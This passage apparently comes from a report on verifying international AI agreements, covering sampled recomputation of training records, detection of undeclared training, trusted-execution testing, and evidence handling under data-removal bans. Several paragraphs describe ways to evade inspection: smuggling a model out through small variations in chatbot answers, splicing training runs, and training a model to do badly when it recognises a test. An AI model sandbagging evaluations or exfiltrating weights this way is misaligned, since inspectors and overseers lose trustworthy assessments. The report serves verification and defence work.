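| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 3 percent |

Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example, in which 3,200 checks detect false reporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence.

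The last row is the most worrying because a violation could be short. A developer might give a model a forbidden skill in one brief stage near the end of training and falsify only that segment, which would be 0.01 percent of a 10,000-segment record. Inspectors would therefore want to check some segments every time, such as the last ones before release, and choose the rest at random.

The formula also assumes that recomputation exposes every false segment it checks. If a loose tolerance lets half of them through, 299 checks catch a 1 percent fraud only about 78 percent of the time, and inspectors need 598 checks to get back to 95 percent. A tight tolerance can make honest segments fail by accident. If one in 1,000 does, 299 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 26 percent of the time, so inspectors should repeat a failed check before they accuse anyone.

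The formula's most important assumption is that the declared record is complete. If a developer secretly trains a second model and leaves it out of the record, every declared segment can still be true, and inspectors could check them all and find nothing wrong.

### Training that is missing from the record, or never happened

Inspectors can look for undeclared training by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. If 100,000 chips run for 30 days, they provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 60 million, the developer has to explain the other 12 million. In practice this comparison is imprecise, because the same chip can use less than 1 percent of its capacity on one job and around 90 percent on another. A developer could also run a job efficiently, declare it as inefficient, and use the spare capacity for undeclared training. Baker and colleagues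 suggest using power meters and other sensors to reduce the uncertainty, but expect sizeable errors to remain.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would make it hard for a developer to get a secret model out of the data centre, because every outgoing message would have to match a declared job. The developer could still hide the model in tiny variations in an ordinary chatbot's answers to customers. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, the designers estimate that this could carry about 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of that channel. But a developer could use the secret model inside the building without sending it anywhere. The device also can't detect data centres that inspectors don't know about, so to find those they would depend on chip tracking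 that starts at the factory, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

A developer might also declare training that never happened, to hide other uses of its chips. It could join stretches of different training runs and present them as one. Only the joins would be false, so a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment. They also suggest requiring the developer to start from weights that inspectors can confirm are random, and checking that each checkpoint shows signs of memorising the data the model has just seen, as a genuine one should. Researchers had run only limited experiments on these defences. Another defence, putting the training data in a random order, doesn't suit methods in which the model generates new training data as it learns.

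### Testing a model inside a trusted execution environment

Recomputation can show how a developer made a model, but an agreement might also require tests of what the model can do. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't see into, could keep the developer from seeing the test questions in advance and the inspectors from copying the weights.

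Both sides first read and approve the test program. The developer then supplies the encrypted weights and the inspectors supply their encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test, and uses a secret key to sign the result and a hash of the weights and code. The inspectors compare this hash with one from the machines that serve the model to users, which should show whether they tested the model that the developer uses. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

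*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, reports what it is running. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip starts only with software that carries a valid signature, and a separate processor verifies the chip's signed statement of what it is running. Inspectors who rely on that statement are trusting the keys, the manufacturer and the processor.

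Scher and Thiergart thought the method was mostly solved in principle but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a government. When they wrote, the H100's protection covered only one chip at a time, while a large model needs many. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, which matters when the host owns the building and can open the machine. They estimated that a version fit for inspections was one to four years away.

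Baker and colleagues were no more confident in these security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A government might also be able to have a weakness built into a chip at the factory, especially if the manufacturer is in its own country. Software updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the circuits is permanent. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to the same paper.

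*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still concludes that protected environments on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Partly for this reason, they designed their device so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. A cluster of the inspectors' own chips therefore looks safer for a first agreement, although it is slower to build.

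Better chips wouldn't solve the problem of weak tests. A developer could train a model to do badly when it recognises a test, and inspectors sometimes need to retrain a model to find out what it can do. When both sides have approved a program weeks earlier, inspectors have little room to follow up a surprising answer. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending human inspectors with broad access to the code instead. The inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with home until what they had learned was out of date, which might take a few months or a couple of years.

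### What inspectors lose under a removal ban

If nothing can leave an inspected country, that country needs its own trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that partial recomputation would take one to five years to develop, partly because the two sides have to agree on hardware that neither could have sabotaged.

**Illustration.** A rough price for the chips follows from the sampling numbers. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and divides the record into 10,000 equal segments. Checking 299 of them means repeating about 3 percent of the work, which would keep about 3,000 chips busy for as long as the original training took. At $30,000 each, they would cost

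3,000 × $30,000 = $90 million,

before the building, power and guards. Cutting the record into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce this to about 300 chips and $9 million, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Storage is cheap by comparison. Ten thousand checkpoints of 2 terabytes each would cost about $900,000 to store at the drive price that Baker and colleagues used, though the optimiser's state would multiply that several times.

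The host also controls the building and its electricity, so it can cut the power during an awkward check and blame the grid, or keep inspectors waiting at the gate for a safety review. Backup generators and a rule that counts long delays as violations would help, but the inspectors can't move to another site if relations break down.

Finding enough experts may be harder than finding the money. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Only some of them could find a deliberately hidden flaw in an AI chip. Fewer still would get a security clearance from their own government, be acceptable to the host and agree to live at a data centre abroad. A single team could examine records from several countries if all the evidence could go to one place.

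A removal ban also prevents a laboratory in another country from repeating the work. In one respect, this is easier to make up for in AI than in chemistry, because two computer clusters can work on identical copies of the same segment, whereas the laboratories that tested Iraq's warhead fragments for VX each had different fragments. The host could allow a second cluster on its territory, with chips from another manufacturer and staff from another country. The two clusters would be unlikely to share a hidden flaw, although both would still be in buildings that the host controls.

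A greater loss is the chance to examine old evidence with later methods. Tests of AI models are still crude, and a test invented in 2028 might reveal an ability that inspectors missed in 2026. Baker and colleagues note that governments could store programs securely until better checks exist, which might deter a developer that expects to fool only today's methods. But Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping some data for only a few days to protect users' privacy. Under a removal ban, the host would decide whether to keep old evidence and whether foreign inspectors could return to examine it.

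Governments outside the agreement would have the least reason to believe the result. Raw measurements from an American chemical sample can go to The Hague, but the values inside an AI model are too revealing to send abroad. A third country would see only "pass" or "fail" from a machine it can't examine, in a building that belongs to the accused. An honest host would also find a false accusation hard to disprove. Baker and colleagues note that a host may trust an international agency more than a rival's inspectors, though an agency takes longer to set up and has no spies of its own. An agency would probably also persuade more outsiders.

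### When the host destroys the files

A digital file doesn't wear out, so if inspectors hold its hash, the host can keep the file for years without anyone watching. When the host produces the file, the inspectors hash it again and know at once whether it is the same one. A seal can't give the same assurance for a chemical sample, because the vial can leak, its contents can break down, and each test uses some of them up.

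But inspectors can't use the hash to recover a file that the host has deleted. If they send part of a chemical sample abroad, it still exists after the host has cleaned the plant and burned the paperwork. Inspectors of an AI developer would have only 32 bytes, which prove that a file existed but don't show what was in it. A removal ban therefore does more harm when the host would rather destroy evidence than falsify it.

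The proposals deal with this by assuming that the host keeps its files. Cankaya and colleagues require it to store everything the device has hashed for as long as the agreement demands. *OVIG* likewise assumes that the provider keeps its evidence available and that everyone involved acts to earn the most money. A company that loses its payment when a file is missing has a good reason to make backups, but a government hiding a military project might be willing to pay the penalty.

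The agreement could count a missing file as a violation in itself. That would discourage deletion, but drives sometimes fail, and the inspectors would have to either punish a host for an accidental loss or accept the same excuse from a host that had deleted the file. Even if they were sure the host had deleted it on purpose, they wouldn't know whether the host was hiding a small breach or a very large one.

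A hash also can't show that a record was true when the developer made it. If an engineer falsifies a log on Monday and the inspectors receive its hash on Tuesday, the hash will match the false log. Hashing data as it crosses the cable leaves less time for someone to change it beforehand.

### Ways to recover some of the loss

Jointly sealed copies are the simplest protection against deletion, and they comply with even an absolute ban on removal. The developer puts a second copy of the record in a vault in the host state, the inspectors check its hash before the vault is closed, and both governments seal it. The jointly held portion of a chemical sample at an American plant works the same way. A second vault in another city would protect against fires and failed drives. The host could still force its way in, but it couldn't credibly claim that a broken seal was an accident. The copies would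 do little to convince third countries, since the evidence and the machines that read it would still be on the host's territory.

An encrypted copy could go abroad if the two sides divided the key. The developer encrypts the file and combines the key with a random number of the same length. The inspectors get the random number, and the host keeps the combined result. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key, but together they restore it. The inspectors can hold the file where the host can't delete it, but they can't read it without the host's part.

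But the host can destroy its part of the key, which makes the copy abroad useless. The two sides could instead divide the key into three parts, any two of which can open the file, and give the third to a neutral country. The inspectors could then open the file with the neutral country's help even if the host refused. The host might not agree to this, because two foreign governments could read its most valuable file without its consent. It also could not take the copy back if someone later stole the key or broke the encryption. A divided key is therefore better suited to logs, which lose much of their value with time, than to weights.

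Scher and Thiergart also mention putting the trusted cluster in a neutral third country. This option does the most to reduce the host's control of the building and its power supply. Two rivals could share one cluster instead of building one each, and other governments would have more reason to believe the results. But the files would have to leave the host state, so a country with a removal ban would have to change its law first. Both rivals would also have to trust the neutral country's guards and its defences against hackers. Any government that wanted the world's most advanced models would know which building to attack. The cluster would still need advanced chips, which few countries make, so moving it wouldn't settle the argument over hardware.

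Narrow exceptions to the ban might be easier to accept. The host could always let hashes and agreed test results leave, and allow more only when a check fails twice and the two sides can't agree why. As with nuclear samples, the right to send one disputed item abroad would help inspectors more than extra routine checks. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* checks a few layers at a time, so the disputed item could be much smaller than a full checkpoint, which contains the entire model. If a 2-terabyte model had 100 layers of equal size, a disputed block of two layers would be 40 gigabytes, or 2 percent of the weights. A rival couldn't run the model with that, though it might learn something about the design.

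The host could also agree to release a disputed file after a fixed delay. Scher and Thiergart thought that the secrets an inspector learns might be obsolete within a couple of years if the technology moved quickly, and by then the loss to the developer could be modest. A delay is less suitable for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the model would still be dangerous long after it stopped being competitive.
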